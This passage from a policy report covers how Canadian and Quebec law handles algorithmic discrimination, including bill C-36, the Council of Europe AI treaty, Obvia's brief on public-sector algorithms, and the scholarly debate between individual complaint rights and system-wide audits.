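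In February 2025, Canada signed the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries that join must ensure that people affected by AI can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. Signing did not change Canadian law, and Quebec would have to legislate on matters within its own jurisdiction. The Council also set up an expert committee to draft a non-binding recommendation on AI and equality. In a study for the Council, *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2018), the law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that equality bodies hire technical experts and that public bodies discuss planned AI projects with the equality bodies.

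### The ombudsman and the state's own algorithms

In 2026, Quebec's ombudsman, the Protecteur du citoyen, addressed the use of AI in public services. The ombudsman can investigate a public body's conduct without a complaint, on behalf of a group or an individual, but can only recommend changes and has no authority over retailers.

One of the submissions came from Obvia, a Quebec network of more than 300 researchers who study the social effects of AI. Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026), in *Encadrer l’usage de l’IA dans les services publics*, cite a public inventory of 258 algorithms in the provincial administration. Schools use some to help prevent students from dropping out, and Revenu Québec, the tax agency, uses one to identify files at risk of non-compliance. At ten examinations a year, the Commission would need almost 26 years to examine all 258.

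In their brief, Nantel and colleagues ask for clear, accessible ways to identify, contest and correct algorithmic errors, and for independent audits of security and data protection when the state relies on contractors. They also warn that a group that police have profiled will be over-represented in justice data, so an automated service may target its members even more. Another concern is that some people give up on a public service because they can't manage the online forms, and the brief cites the employment ministry's UNIR software as an example. A complaint route can do little for someone who never applied. The researchers propose an offline alternative that is as fast and as good as the digital one.

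*Algorithmes, systèmes d’IA et services publics* (2024), by France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, contains recommendations on the rights of people who deal with automated public services.

### Bills in Ottawa and Quebec City

Canada has no general AI statute. A federal bill, C-27, would have made companies reduce the risk of biased output from high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The law firm Fasken (2026) remarked on the "conspicuous silence on AI legislation" in the national AI strategy that the government released on 4 June 2026. Two bills followed within days. C-34 deals with online safety on social media and chatbots (Droit-inc, *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée*, 2026). C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses and had its first reading on 15 June (Parliament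 of Canada, *C-36*, 2026).

C-36 has no equivalent of the earlier bill's AI rules, but it would reduce secrecy about automated systems. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a person could ask for a plain-language explanation of an automated prediction, recommendation or decision, whether the system learned from data or followed fixed rules. It would need to have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, according to another firm, WeirFoulds, and organisations would have to describe their use of such systems in their privacy policies.

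If Quebec adopted the word "recommendation", Mireille's retailer could no longer avoid explaining the ranking by saying that a recruiter had glanced at it. As it stands, the federal bill would help someone denied a loan by a bank's model more than it would help Mireille, because Quebec's privacy law governs most companies in the province.

Bill C-36 would set penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and up to $25 million or 5% for certain offences, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The bill would also move enforcement for businesses from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. In *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), the campaign group OpenMedia objects that the cabinet would appoint the new commission and that the commission would report to the minister responsible for attracting AI investment. Global News' *How the federal government's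 proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) reports that experts have both praised and criticised the plan.

Members of Parliament were beginning to study C-36 on 1 December 2026. *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* (Morin, 2026) reports that the Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but complains that the commissioner would answer only to the government. Even if the bill passes, it may not take effect until about 2030 (Parliament Audit, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

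Quebec has no AI statute either, although the Conseil de l'innovation recommended a framework law in 2024. Hébert-Bernier (2026) reported in *Élections* that the main parties went into the October 2026 election with different ideas about AI in society and in the state. Bills that the old Assembly had not passed lapsed with the election, and the new Assembly appears to have no government bill on AI before it. The Parti Québécois would need another party's votes to pass one, as it would to change the Quebec Charter.

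### Whether human rights law is enough

Few people dispute that human rights law applies to AI. The disagreement is about what else, if anything, it needs.

On discrimination, Ottawa comes closest to leaving the law as it is, since it now proposes no AI statute. Some scholars think critics underrate existing law. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued that British and European rules against direct discrimination cover more algorithms than lawyers tend to assume. Employers can rarely justify direct discrimination under those rules. General law also still applies when a vendor switches techniques.

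Carpentier and St-Laurent, in the Commission's 2020 brief, and the privacy regulator both favour adapting the law in places. They argue that the present law is not enough, because a right to equality doesn't help people who can't find out what happened to them. Kleinberg and colleagues would add that the same law becomes much more effective once companies have to keep evidence.

Edwards and Veale are more sceptical of relying on individuals. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that people mostly lack the time and expertise to use a right to an explanation, and they put more hope in impact assessments, certification and better design. Their argument also applies to complaints. If a tool denies 2,400 people a fair chance and 24 of them complain, it makes sense to look for the fault before anyone applies.

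Defenders of complaints can reply that many faults appear only once a system is in use. A vendor's assessment would probably miss the five applicants whose speech a program can't transcribe, or a bias the retailer introduced through its instructions to a language model. Assessments also don't compensate anyone, and the company usually chooses the assessor. New York's experience gives this reply some support, though it may show only that the city wrote a weak law.

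Margot Kaminski argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) against choosing between individual rights and system-wide oversight, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. The Obvia researchers seem to agree, since they ask for both ways to contest errors and audits. Combining the two is probably the most sensible position in principle, but both need funding. Ten examinations would cost $500,000, which is what the Commission spends to close about 200 ordinary files. Many of those files come from people who know who discriminated against them and are waiting for an answer.
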